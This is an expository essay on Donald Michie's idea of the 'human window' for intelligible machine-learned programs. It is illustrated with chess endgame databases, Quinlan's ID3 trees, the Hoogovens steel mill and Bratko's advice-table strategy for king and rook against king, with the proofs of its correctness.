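# Explaining machine-learned behaviour by splitting it into subgoals a person can check

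## Why a correct learned program can be unreadable

A machine-learning procedure constructs a rule from examples or from a record of trial and error. Even when the rule gives the right answers, a person reading it may find nothing she recognises as a reason. One remedy is to split the task into subgoals, which are intermediate results that bring the task closer to completion, and to give each subgoal a short rule that a person can read and check separately. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, developed this idea with students and colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on chess endgames. Researchers have since tried versions of it on game-playing agents, language models and neural networks.

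### Chess endgames and their databases

An endgame is the last stage of a chess game, when few pieces remain. Researchers name an endgame by listing White's pieces and then Black's, with K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, N for knight and P for pawn. KQKR is king and queen against king and rook, and KRK is king and rook against a king alone. The name may also include the square a piece stands on. KPa7KR is king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn on a7, one step from the far edge of the board, where it would become a queen. A ply is a single move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply make two ply.

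A game tree has a branch for every legal move from a position, then for every reply, and so on to the end of the game. These trees grow quickly. In king and rook against king and knight, the rook's side has at most 22 moves and the knight's side at most 16, so three ply starting with the rook's side allow up to 7,744 lines of play.

When few pieces remain, a computer can build an endgame database, a table that gives the true value, and sometimes the best move, for every position of the endgame. The computation uses no chess judgement and works backwards from the checkmates, which are lost for the player to move. It marks as won every position from which the player to move can reach a lost position, and as lost every position in which every available move gives the opponent a won position. It repeats these two steps until no new marks appear, and the remaining positions are draws.

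Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Michie's circle, explains why chess endgames are attractive for research. They have few enough pieces for a computer to enumerate every position, yet they can still be hard for people. KPa7KR with White to move has 209,718 legal positions, and the chess masters Shapiro consulted believed that nobody could ever write a complete set of rules for identifying the won ones. A database can also serve as an oracle, Shapiro's term for a source that supplies the right answer for any example a learning program needs. A human expert or the course of events can also be an oracle.

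### Learning a rule from examples

The Edinburgh group's main learning program was ID3, which Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, wrote in response to a challenge from Michie. ID3 works on cases that someone has described by attributes, which are features that a program can compute and a rule can test. It builds a decision tree from cases whose class is already known. The tree is a rule that classifies a new case by a branching series of tests on its attributes.

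Shapiro illustrates this with the question of whether to use an umbrella. There are three attributes: the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. Given a handful of examples, ID3 produces this tree:

- Weather dry or blustery: do not use it.
- Weather wet:
  - Sheltered: do not use it.
  - Not sheltered:
    - Already soaked: do not use it.
    - Not soaked: use it.

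To build the tree, ID3 has to decide which attribute to test first. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, sets out the criterion, which comes from information theory. If a group contains $p$ cases of one class and $n$ of the other, the information still needed to settle the class of a case is

$$I(p,n) = -\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n}$$

bits. This is zero when the group holds a single class and one bit when the classes are equal in number. Testing an attribute splits the group into subgroups. ID3 averages $I$ over the subgroups, weighting each by its size, and subtracts the result from the original figure. The difference is the attribute's information gain. ID3 tests the attribute with the largest gain, then repeats the procedure inside each subgroup until every subgroup holds one class.

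The umbrella problem has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of values, and only one of them calls for an umbrella, so the entropy before any test is $I(1,11)$, about 0.41 bits. Testing the weather first settles the eight dry and blustery combinations, for a gain of about 0.14 bits. Testing either shelter or whether you are soaked would gain about 0.09, so ID3 puts weather at the top. The other two attributes tie among the four wet combinations, so ID3 could have put "soaked" above "sheltered" and produced a different tree that gives the same answers.

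For a large collection of cases, ID3 starts with a small random sample and builds a tree that classifies it correctly. It then runs the tree on all the other cases, adds some of the misclassified ones to the sample, and builds a new tree from scratch. Quinlan reports that a few rounds were enough for collections of up to 30,000 cases with up to 50 attributes. If the examples cover every combination of attribute values that can occur, and no two cases with the same values belong to different classes, the finished tree is certain to be right everywhere, but it may still make no sense to a person reading it.

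### The masters at Toronto

The best-known example of a correct program that people could not understand involved no learning. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a database of about four million positions from the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook (KQKR) to a computing congress in Toronto. With best play the queen's side wins from all but a few starting positions, and masters can ordinarily expect to win with the queen against human opponents. Thompson's program played the rook's side and, at each turn, looked up the move that delayed defeat longest.

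The International Masters Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the queen's side. According to Michie and Johnston's *The Creative Computer* (1984), neither master could win in many attempts, although every position they faced was a theoretical win for them. In this endgame, players learn never to separate the king from the rook it protects. The program repeatedly separated them, because the table held narrow, convoluted lines of play that delayed the loss as long as possible.

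Berliner and Day wanted to know what ideas lay behind the defence, but Thompson could only tell them that the moves were in the table. In a 1977 report, which van Emden and Vellino quote in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Michie wrote that this was because the table had an entry for every position but nothing that corresponded to a goal or theme, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

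Both accounts go back to Michie, and neither gives the number of games. The defeat is a separate matter from the opacity, since a strong human defender might also have held out against Berliner and Day and then explained the play to them. The Toronto games were new because the program played flawlessly and neither it nor the man who made it could explain how.

### A fast tree that no master could read

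A learning program can compress a giant table into a compact rule, but Quinlan's work on king and rook against king and knight showed that the result can still be unreadable. Michie had set the original problem for a class at Stanford in 1978. The task was to decide from patterns on the board, without searching ahead, whether the knight's side is lost in two ply. This means that whatever the knight's side does, the rook's side can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A chess master can recognise such a position within seconds.

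Quinlan then moved on to "lost in three ply", in which the rook's side moves first and must find a move that leaves the opponent in that condition. This is much harder. According to Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, masters can need up to half a minute for such a position and sometimes get it wrong.

Quinlan worked out 49 attributes by hand. Using these, ID3 took 34 seconds on a Cyber 172 computer to build a tree of 177 nodes from 715 training cases. The tree ran five times faster than the best search program Quinlan could write for the same job, which had taken him months.

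The figure of 715 is probably the total number of distinct cases, not the size of a sample. Quinlan's later paper describes a chess problem with the same numbers, in which 1.4 million positions, described by 49 yes-or-no attributes, produced only 715 distinct descriptions. He puts the correct tree there at about 150 nodes, so the two accounts do not match in every detail. A tree that is right on all 715 descriptions is right on all 1.4 million positions, so accuracy was not the problem.

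Michie writes that a chess master found the tree "completely opaque" and could not make sense of even scattered parts of it. Michie describes no formal test of the master's comprehension, but reports that the Edinburgh group repeatedly had the same problem with other chess material, and that industrial partners had it in process control and in finding faults on circuit boards.

A tree can be opaque even when a person chose every attribute in it, partly because of its size. The umbrella tree has three tests and Quinlan's has 84. The order of the tests probably matters as well. ID3 ranks attributes by how well they sort the examples, which depends on frequencies, while a player thinks about threats and plans. Many different trees usually fit the same examples, and ID3 isn't designed to find the one a player would have drawn. Quinlan mentions a medical case in which the gain criterion selected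 the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, although specialists judged other attributes more relevant. The cause was a known bias of the criterion towards attributes with many values. The chess attributes had only two values each, so that bias cannot explain the master's trouble, but the case shows that a test can score well on information gain without being the one an expert would think to make.

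Some learned rules are readable. In the 1970s Ryszard Michalski and colleagues at the University of Illinois induced rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases. On 376 new cases the rules were more than 99 percent accurate. Rules that the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had supplied in interviews were 83 percent accurate, and 93 percent after he worked hard to improve them. Jacobsen then adopted the machine's rules for his own reference. Shapiro notes that experts could understand the machine's rules and check them in their heads at that level of complexity, but the endgames were harder.

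### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Whether an opaque program can be left as it is and explained afterwards depends on whether the explanation must be faithful or merely plausible. A faithful explanation matches how the program reaches its output, whereas a plausible one only has to sound right to the listener.

The umbrella tree shows the difference. Someone who had watched its answers for a while might sum them up as "use an umbrella when it is wet and you have no shelter". That summary agrees with the tree on 11 of the 12 combinations and fails for the person who is already soaked. A rule that tested "soaked" before "sheltered" would agree on all 12 but still misdescribe the order of the tree's tests. This matters little for umbrellas but a great deal for a program that will be run on cases nobody has examined, because an account that reproduces past answers in some other way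 gives little assurance about the next one.

An explanation can be faithful and still useless, as "This is the entry in the table" is for any move in Thompson's defence. A commentator could say something more helpful, such as that the rook left its king in order to threaten a check from behind, but no step in the making of the table involved that purpose. A program that searches the game tree could instead print every line it examined, but Michie and Johnston point out that the printout might run to a million nodes, or a hundred million. They recall the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes and the volume of readings led the operators into more mistakes. They conclude that a friendlier display on top of the same program would not be enough. The program itself has to represent its problem in concepts that its users already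 have.

### The Hoogovens mill

Michie's group liked to cite a steelworks to show that the kind of confusion that is harmless in a chess master can do harm elsewhere. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens opened a highly automated hot-strip mill, which rolls slabs of hot steel into thin sheet, at IJmuiden near Amsterdam. Output fell, although management had expected it to rise.

Consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the design of the link between operators and machine. According to the *New Scientist* report that Michie and Johnston quote, the operators did not fully understand the control theory behind the programs, and became so unsure of themselves that they sometimes left the control pulpits unmanned. They intervened late, when things were very clearly going wrong, and productivity dropped below that of plants with traditional controls. The existing displays showed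 only the current state, so the consultants recommended ones that would help operators predict the process and understand the automation's decisions.

In Van Emden and Vellino's version of the story, which they offer only as a rough one, the operators at first overrode the computer when it was working well, learned from this not to intervene, and then missed the real faults. The *New Scientist* passage describes only the operators standing back. The software was not the only cause, because the new mill enclosed the path of the steel and the operators could not see what they were rolling. Engineers had designed the control program, rather than a machine learning it, so Hoogovens is evidence about supervising a system that one does not understand, however the system was made. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that designers of this kind of automation may regard the human operator as unreliable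 and try to design the operator out, yet still leave some tasks to people.

Shapiro takes the episode as a warning that professionals who cannot follow a system's reasoning may refuse to use it, even when they know it outperforms them on average, or may use it but overrule it at the wrong moment. Michie and Johnston illustrate the reluctance with a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. It could not explain its answers, and doctors kept using it only under pressure from their superiors.

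### Understanding a rule and checking it

To avoid these problems, Shapiro requires that a person be able to understand a rule and check it by applying it mentally to any given case. Michie poses the same two requirements as questions for the expert who reviews a newly induced rule.

Understanding a program is different from being able to check it mentally, as Quinlan's tree shows. A patient player could take a single position, work through the tests along one branch and reach the correct verdict without knowing why those tests settle the matter. Someone can also understand how a program works but be unable to work through it unaided. Shapiro judged in 1983 that some programs of the day failed the demand for understanding and almost all failed the demand for mental checking. Michie called the range of programs that satisfy both demands the human window.

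## What a person can both understand and carry out

The limits of the human window come from memory and calculation, and a program can use more of one to reduce its need for the other. Michie and Johnston give the example of square roots. A pupil can work out each root when she needs it, or she can write the squares of every number she is likely to meet in a long table and find roots by reading it backwards. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1982) described a range of programs for the same task, all equally complete and correct, that balance memory and calculation differently. In his view, the best balance depends on how readily available memory and computing time are.

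People calculate slowly and can keep only a few things in mind at once. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes the human window as a limit that the biology of the brain places on computation and storage. Michie and Johnston draw it as a narrow band in the middle of a spectrum between programs that search ahead, whose full working is far too long to read, and programs that look up answers, which have no working to show. A program's position on this spectrum doesn't depend on its strength, so a weak program can be as hard to follow as a strong one.

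### Four ways to play queen against rook

Van Emden and Vellino (2010) reconstructed Michie's idea from KQKR, the endgame in which Thompson's table had defeated the masters at Toronto. They were replying to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following written instructions, and concluded that a computer could do the same without understanding anything. They simplified the instructions to a library that holds a ready answer for every message, and argued that no such library could exist for ordinary conversation.

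Van Emden and Vellino calculate that a vocabulary of 1,024 words allows $2^{500}$ messages of 50 words, then divide by four because language is redundant. This understates the correction, because text that compresses to a quarter of its length has a quarter as many bits. That leaves about $2^{125}$ messages, or $4 \times 10^{37}$, which is still far too many to store. For a chess endgame, however, such a library exists in Thompson's table. Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that looking up a move in it involves no thought, and they compare it with three other programs for the same endgame.

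They judge each program by the two demands that define the human window. A program is human-intelligible if it meets the first, and human-executable if a person can carry it out on a given case without a computer.

**The full table** pairs every position with a best move. Van Emden and Vellino give it about four million entries, while ChessBase's *How God plays chess* counts 1.9 million legal positions, perhaps because it counts each arrangement of the pieces once rather than once for each player to move. Van Emden and Vellino note that someone could print the table like a telephone directory. At 400 entries per page, four million entries would fill 10,000 pages, but finding a move would be simple. The table is therefore executable, but it isn't intelligible because its entries give no reasons.

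**Full search** is a program that contains little more than the rules of chess and the principle that whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. A person can understand it and easily check that it is correct, but she can't carry it out, because she would have to follow every line of moves and replies to the end of the game. People can hold only a few layers of moves in short-term memory, and most endgame positions are many layers from the end.

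One kind of program consists of rules that each pair a class of positions with a move. To build it, one starts with a table of the best move in each position and groups the positions that share a best move. A learning program then looks for features that distinguish each group, and a single rule replaces all of that group's entries. The rules take much less memory than the table but somewhat more work per move, since the player has to test the position for the features. Van Emden and Vellino count such a program as executable, and as intelligible if the features make sense to a person.

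That proviso matters because Quinlan's opaque tree was a similar compressed table, although it classified positions instead of giving moves. Grouping positions by their best move may make the result even harder to understand, because the same move can be best in two positions for unrelated reasons.

A chess expert divides the win into stages and treats each as a subgame, which a player wins by reaching any of a set of positions from which the rest of the endgame is easier to win. Rules pair each class of position with a subgame, and the program searches only that subgame's tree, which is much shallower than the tree for the whole endgame. Van Emden and Vellino report that such a program needs more memory than full search but runs quickly on a cheap laptop. A person can say what she is trying to achieve at each stage, and she can also find the moves if the trees are shallow enough.

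| Program | Memory | Calculation | Intelligible | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Most | One look-up | No | Yes, from a printed copy |
| Rules giving moves | Less | A few tests on the position | Only if the tests make sense to a player | Yes |
| Rules giving subgames | Less again | A few tests and a short search | Yes | Yes, if the subgames are few and shallow |
| Full search | Least | Most | Yes | No |

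Intelligibility starts at the search end of this range and executability at the table end. The human window is the region where they overlap.

### The curve of undominated programs

Van Emden and Vellino represent every possible program for KQKR as a point on a graph, with processor cycles on one axis and bytes of memory on the other. One program dominates another if it is faster without needing more memory, or uses less memory without being slower. Someone who cares only about speed and memory has no reason to choose a dominated program. The undominated programs form a curve that economists call a Pareto frontier.

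Full search is at one end of the curve and the full table is at the other. To find the shape between them, van Emden and Vellino consider how a programmer could improve each extreme. Full search becomes faster if it stores its results, a technique called memoization that Michie introduced in 1968. The first results stored save a great deal of repeated work, and later ones save less. The table becomes smaller if the programmer compresses it, but each entry then takes time to decode, and each further reduction in size adds more decoding time than the one before. Near either end, a small increase in one resource therefore greatly reduces the other, so the curve bends towards the corner of the graph where time and memory are both low.

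The programs built on rules and subgames lie in that bend. They use modest amounts of memory and time, and neither extreme dominates them, because the table needs more memory and full search needs more time. Strictly, only the best versions belong on the curve, since a clumsy set of rules could be both larger and slower than a better one. Van Emden and Vellino give no cycle or byte counts for any of the four programs, so the curve is a sketch based on reasoning, not measurement.

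The comparison also assumes that all the programs do the same job. A player who heads for one subgoal after another may need more moves to win than one who follows the table, so the subgame program counts as equally correct only if the job is to win the endgame, not necessarily in the fewest moves.

### Why more subgames are not always better

An idealised sum shows how much work division can save. Suppose that each player always has 10 legal moves and that a win takes 12 ply. A full search then visits $10^{12}$ lines of play. If the win splits into $k$ subgames of equal depth, with $b$ moves per turn and a total depth of $d$, the number of lines falls to

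$$k \times b^{d/k}.$$

The last column below imagines a person who examines one line a second.

| Subgames | Depth of each | Lines in all | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 32,000 years |
| 2 | 6 | 2,000,000 | 23 days |
| 3 | 4 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 4,000 | 67 minutes |
| 6 | 2 | 600 | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 1 | 120 | 2 minutes |

The first split divides the work by 500,000. Going from six subgames to twelve divides it by only five and doubles what the player has to remember. For each subgame, she needs to know the goal and an entry test, which she uses to decide when to play that subgame.

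A real endgame is more complicated than this sum, which treats every win as passing through the same subgames in the same order. In KQKR, the right subgame depends on the position, so the full list may be much longer than the number of subgames in any one win. The sum also rests on the assumptions that someone has found goals at convenient distances and that reaching one never turns a won position into a draw or a loss.

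The same trade-off between shorter parts and a longer whole appears outside chess. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) had a program learn to sort numbers by repeatedly merging short ordered lists into longer ones. The program's definition of sorting took three rules if it had already learned merging as a separate step, and five if it had not. But merging needed three rules of its own, so the divided version was longer overall, with six rules.

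Van Emden and Vellino conclude that a very fine division into subgames would remain intelligible but would not be executable, because there would be too many subgames. The claim about executability is convincing for someone who has to work from memory, but the claim about intelligibility fails if the division is fine enough. A subgame of depth 1 is already close to a rule that pairs a class of positions with a move. If the expert keeps dividing, the classes shrink until each contains a single position, and the program becomes the full table again, which nobody finds intelligible. Fine parts stay readable only while each goal expresses an idea that a player would recognise, such as confining the enemy king. Even then, someone who understands every part may not see how they combine to force a win.

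### Whose memory, and with what tools

Van Emden and Vellino call the table executable because a person could use a printed copy, but they reject a very fine division into subgames because there are too many to handle. These judgements apply different standards. Nobody could memorise the table's four million entries, and a player with a printed list of 200 shallow subgames could probably work through it, though finding the right entry test would take longer than finding a name in a directory. Each program is therefore executable with paper but not from memory.

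Michie and Johnston's single standard requires both the memory and the calculation to be on a human scale, which excludes the table for its memory demands alone. Shapiro's requirement that a person check a rule mentally is equally strict. This strictness suits someone who must supervise a process while it runs, like the operators at the Hoogovens mill, who had no time to consult 10,000 pages. An engineer reviewing a design at her desk can use paper, so the window is wider for her.

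People also bring different knowledge to a program. A chess master can recognise at a glance a pattern that a beginner has to work out step by step, so a rule that mentions the pattern is short for the master and long for the beginner. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) points out that Michie's scheme had no measure of intelligibility. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) proposed one, the "cognitive window", in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, with separate bounds for learning a program and for using it.

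Their bound on learning concerns the number of programs among which a learner has to find the right one. Suppose that rules come from $m$ templates, that each template has a conclusion and up to $j$ conditions, and that $p$ named concepts can fill these places. The number of possible programs with $n$ rules is then

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}.$$

With two templates, two conditions and five concepts, there are $2 \times 5^3 = 250$ possible rules and more than 15 million possible programs of three rules. Ai and colleagues set the bound $n$ to the number of rules that everyone in a given group can grasp. They conjecture that people taught a program from a larger space perform worse than people who learned from examples alone.

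The bound on use concerns the symbols a person has to keep track of while applying the program. For a single move in noughts and crosses, they count 34 symbols: 12 for the current board and the question of what comes next, 21 for the boards before and after the move, and 1 for the answer "true". They conjecture that a program brings no benefit unless it takes less mental effort to apply than a solution that uses the fewest basic concepts. This is a sensible addition to Michie's idea, because a program that a person can execute is of little use to her if she could do as well without it. Counting symbols is only a rough measure of mental effort, though, because nine squares that form a familiar pattern are easier to remember than nine unrelated ones.

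A computer further extends what a person can carry out, but not what they can understand. With Thompson's table on a laptop, anyone can play the right move in KQKR without understanding it any better. Michie and Johnston trace this complaint back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which a god-king objects that writing is a poor substitute for memory and understanding. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same words back.

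It would be better for the machine to search within each subgame while the person keeps track of the goals. She could then judge whether the program was pursuing a sensible goal, although she would have to trust it to find the moves. This program is not human-executable under the strict definition, but it gives her more control than a bare list of moves. Van Emden and Vellino make a similar point about a tournament in which grandmasters may consult a computer. A grandmaster with a good move in mind is unlikely to give it up just because the computer shows another, but he might if it also gave reasons.

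### Tasks that may have no window

According to van Emden and Vellino, Michie thought the job of machine intelligence was to find out whether each task has a human window and, if it does, to build the program inside it. Whether KQKR has one is less certain than their account suggests. They say that a chess expert can divide the endgame into subgames, but they do not list the subgames or report how the program performed against the table. The masters at Toronto presumably had subgoals too, but these were not enough against perfect defence. According to ChessBase, top players used to call the win easy before they tried it, and Walter Browne, three times champion of the United States, also failed to beat the table.

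The doubt is stronger for harder endgames. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) call a domain "ultra-complex" if no effective human concepts exist for it and experts cannot construct any. Their first candidate was king and two bishops against king and knight. John Roycroft, whom they describe as the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this endgame with a complete database, but tests showed that he had mastered only part of it.

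They then turned to king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest solutions from the database and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three responded, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie suppose that the problem's complexity awed the others. That is possible, but people leave requests unanswered for many reasons, so ten missing replies are weak evidence that the phases do not exist.

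*can we solve chess one day* (2010), a post on R. J. Lipton's blog, describes a position in which White can force checkmate in 99 moves. The only winning first move is a quiet king move from f2 to g2. The post describes it as "a move neither of us understands" and expresses doubt that any human would find it.

None of this proves that a window is missing, because a later player or program may discover a concept that earlier ones failed to find. Roycroft's partial success also suggests that a task can have a window over some of its positions and not others. Michie's spectrum contains only programs that are complete and correct, but a task with no readable program of that kind may still have a readable one that is good but imperfect. Masters, for example, can ordinarily win KQKR against human opponents with rules that fail against the table.

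### Cheap for a machine, readable for a person

Van Emden and Vellino claim that introducing concepts that mean something to a person "saves dollars". On the graph of programs they draw a second set of curves, each showing the combinations of speed and memory that a buyer can get for a given price. The cheapest computer that can play KQKR is the one whose curve just touches the curve of programs. The programs' curve bends towards the low-cost corner and the computers' curve bends away from it, so they touch somewhere in the middle, near the programs that use such concepts, in the form of rules and subgames.

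Michie and Johnston had argued nearly the opposite. They thought the relative difficulty of memory and calculation differs so much between brains and machines that the best methods for each are bound to diverge. They expected falling prices to tempt people into building ever larger tables, and thought designers would have to give up some performance for transparency. They considered this loss acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper relative to people.

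Both arguments use the same trade-off but assume different prices. When memory is cheap, the best choice moves towards relying on the table. Van Emden and Vellino concede that their saving exists only in an idealised market, since even the cheapest real computer can now hold the whole KQKR table.

A program for the full game of chess has to fall somewhere between a lookup table and a complete search, because the table would need about $10^{50}$ entries, or $10^{51}$ bytes at ten bytes each, and the search would never finish. Yet the programs that play at grandmaster strength are not readable. Van Emden and Vellino's example is Deep Fritz, and they can only imagine a version rebuilt to operate in the human window. Quinlan's tree was also fast but opaque.

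The graph shows only the bytes and cycles a program uses, not how readable it is. If a programmer took a clear set of rules and replaced every meaningful name with an arbitrary code of the same length, the program would stay at the same point on the graph, but a player could no longer read it. A program that needs little memory and calculation can be small enough for a person to carry out. For her to understand it, someone must also choose subgoals that correspond to ideas she already has or can learn.

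## Splitting a game into subgames with goals of their own

Chess textbooks already divide many endgames into stages, so a programmer can start from subgoals that players know. Huberman (1968), in *A Program to Play Chess End Games*, described a program that used a model very close to the one in these books. The program looked for a way to force a position "better" than the present one, instead of searching all the way to checkmate, and used a second test, "worse", to discard moves that weakened its position. When it reached the better position, it started again from there. Each endgame had its own definitions of "better" and "worse".

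Michie and a class of graduate students at the University of Illinois developed this idea into Advice Language 1 (AL1), in which a chess expert writes the goals and the computer finds moves that reach them. Van Emden and Vellino describe playing KQKR as a series of subgames and credit the approach to Michie's Advice Language.

### Advice and forcing trees

Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, a doctoral thesis that Michie supervised, explains how AL1 works. The expert writes an advice table for each endgame. Each rule in the table recognises a class of positions by a few yes-or-no tests and supplies a list of pieces of advice, in order of preference. A piece of advice contains:

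- a better goal, which is the result to reach;
- a holding goal, which is a condition that has to stay true on the way;
- a move constraint, which limits the first moves that the program considers and can put them in order;
- a depth bound, which limits how many ply ahead the program looks.

Both kinds of goal come in two versions, one for each player's turn, so a full piece of advice has six parts.

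The program takes the first piece of advice and searches for a forcing tree, a part of the game tree that shows how to reach the better goal whatever the opponent does. The tree's root is the current position, and it has one move wherever the program is to play and every legal reply wherever the opponent is to play. Every position after the root satisfies the holding goal, the first move obeys the move constraint, and every branch reaches the better goal within the depth bound. If the program finds no such tree, it tries the next piece of advice.

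A forcing tree is small because it contains only one move per position for one of the players. A lone king never has more than eight moves, so a five-ply tree against it ends in at most 64 positions. The expert can inspect the tree, and it faithfully explains the move because the program chose the move by finding that tree. The tree also proves that the program can force the subgoal. A failed search does not prove that the subgoal cannot be forced, because the subgoal may lie just beyond the depth bound or need a first move that the constraint excludes.

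### King and rook against king

Beginners learn to win KRK early, but it is surprisingly hard to program. Niblett cites a 1974 report by Zuidema, who had great difficulty writing a program that played it correctly. In 1978 Ivan Bratko, who worked with Michie on AL1, wrote an advice table for it with a single rule that matches every position and supplies five pieces of advice. The program uses the first piece that it can satisfy.

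| Advice | Better goal | Moves considered | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | Checkmate | Checks first, then any move | 3 ply |
| Squeeze | The enemy king has less room | Rook moves | 1 ply |
| Approach | White's king is nearer the critical square | King moves, diagonal ones first | 1 ply |
| Keep room | White's king is no further from its rook | King moves, diagonal ones first | 1 ply |
| Divide | The rook separates the two kings | Any move | 5 ply |

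The room is the rectangle to which the rook confines Black's king. The critical square is the one diagonally next to the rook, on the side of Black's king, and White's king heads there to help the rook. Every goal except checkmate also requires that the rook not be exposed, meaning that Black's king cannot attack it before White's king can defend it. No advice allows stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

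Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2019), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures over Finite Domains*, use a close relative of this strategy. They replace the deeper searches with conditions that a player can test on the board, which gives seven steps in order:

1. Give checkmate if possible.
2. Make a move that guarantees checkmate on the next turn.
3. Squeeze.
4. Approach.
5. Keep room.
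6. Bring the rook home, to a square directly beside White's king.
7. Send the rook to safety on another edge of the board.

Of the 175,168 legal positions with White to move, the strategy squeezes in about two thirds and needs the last step in only 432.

Bratko measured the room by counting its squares, while Janičić and colleagues added the lengths of two adjacent sides. A rook move changes only one of those lengths, so it reduces the number of squares exactly when it reduces the sum.

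One of their illustrations has White's king on d3, the rook on f5 and Black's king on c7. The room covers files a to e and ranks 6 to 8, so it measures 5 + 3 = 8. The table shows the strategy played from this position against one possible defence. The last two columns describe the position after Black's reply. The distance counts only horizontal and vertical steps.

| White's move | Subgoal | Black's reply | Room | King's distance from critical square |
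|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 | 4 |
| 1. Rook to d5 | Squeeze | King to c6 | 6 | 4 |
| 2. King to c4 | Approach | King to b6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3. Rook to c5 | Squeeze | King to b7 | 5 | 3 |
| 4. King to b5 | Approach | King to b8 | 5 | 1 |
| 5. King to b6 | Prepare mate | King to a8 | 5 | 0 |
| 6. Rook to c8 | Checkmate | | | |

On the first move, the rook could also shrink the room by going to e5 or f6, but d5 shrinks it most. Black's king then attacks the rook from c6. No rook move would make the room smaller, so White's king approaches by moving to c4, where it also protects the rook.

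At move 4, the rook could cut the room to 4 by going to c6, but it would be exposed there, with Black's king next to it and White's king two squares away. White's king approaches instead and ends up facing Black's king, with the rook at White's king's side. The rook no longer separates the kings, but the strategy makes an exception for this one pattern. After move 5, Black's only legal move is to a8, where the rook gives mate.

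A player could probably work through these steps without a computer, since most involve comparing a few distances and the hardest requires looking three ply ahead. She could also give a reason for each move. If so, KRK has a program in the human window, although this judgement is based on the rules and not on a trial with players.

### Sound steps that never finish

A program can choose a sound subgoal at every turn and still never win. Niblett gives an example in which White's king is on b6, the rook on d6 and Black's king on b8. White can mate at once by moving the rook to d8. But suppose the program accepts any forced mate within three ply and considers moving the rook to c6 first. This move also forces mate, because Black's king must go to a8 and the rook then mates on c8.

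The program moves the rook to c6 and Black's king goes to a8. If the program now starts a new search, it may find that moving the rook back to d6 forces the king to b8, with mate to follow on d8. It plays that move, Black replies, and the original position returns. Each search finds a forced mate, but the position keeps repeating and Black can claim a draw.

The program can avoid this by playing each forcing tree through to the end before it searches again. Bratko's table also prevents this particular loop by making the program try checks first, so it always finds an immediate mate if there is one.

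A program by Max Bramer of the Open University for king and pawn against king (KPK) had the same gap. He sorted the positions into 19 ranked classes, and the program always moved to a position in the highest class available. Later work showed that this strategy was incorrect. Since the program never turned a won position into a draw, it must have failed to complete some wins. Bramer produced a correct version with 20 classes, while a version that always took the quickest win needed 38.

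Ruling out endless play requires a measure of progress that cannot improve forever. Huberman gave each stage of an endgame a rank and measured progress within a stage by a whole number. She sketched a proof that her KRK program always wins, but Niblett thought a full version would be too tedious. He suggested a simpler argument, based on showing that the program always reduces the area around Black's king.

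Bratko's proof takes this route. It rests on five lemmas, which are smaller results that together prove the main one:

- From any position, White can place the rook safely between the kings within five ply.
- No reply by Black can then expose the rook or break the separation, apart from the one pattern that the strategy allows.
- While White's king is more than two steps from the critical square, it can always approach.
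- Once it is within two steps, White can force a squeeze in at most three moves.
- When the room is down to two squares, the program always mates.

The room starts with a limited number of squares and the program keeps shrinking it, so play must reach the last lemma. A reader who accepts the five lemmas can follow this argument in a minute, but the lemmas need long case-by-case proofs.

### Checking the parts and checking the whole

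Niblett did that case-checking by computer. Running AL1 from every KRK position could have taken a month of processor time, so he worked backwards, as in building an endgame database. For the first lemma, he marked every position with Black to move in which the rook separates the kings, then worked back five ply. The marks covered every legal position with White to move, which proved the lemma. He checked the other lemmas in similar ways.

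He also devised a proof that works backwards from the checkmates through the moves that the table allows, without using the lemmas. AL1 often allows several moves, so Niblett marked a position as won only if every allowed move led to a win, whereas an endgame database requires only one winning move. Any position left unmarked at the end would be one from which the program might repeat positions forever.

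After less than 15 minutes of processor time, there were none. Niblett left Divide out of this calculation because its goal remains a condition of the later advice and the program needs Divide only once. Adding Divide's five ply and one reply by Black gave a limit of 69 ply for the whole win, compared with 77 in Bratko's proof.

The second, exhaustive proof is simpler to run and gives the tighter limit, but Niblett calls it "less transparent to the human reader". It shows that the strategy wins, but only the lemmas explain why. It also assumes that the program starts a new search on every move. If a strategy has to follow deeper forcing trees to the end, only a proof by lemmas works.

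### A proof for boards of every size

Janičić and colleagues repeated both kinds of proof with modern tools. A C program worked backwards through all 175,168 positions in about five seconds. It exposed bugs in their first version of the strategy and then confirmed that the corrected version always wins within 33 moves.

They used two other systems for the argument by lemmas, URSA and Isabelle/HOL. URSA is a constraint solver that turns the negation of a lemma into a logical formula and searches for a position that satisfies it. If no such position exists, the lemma holds. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof against a fixed logic.

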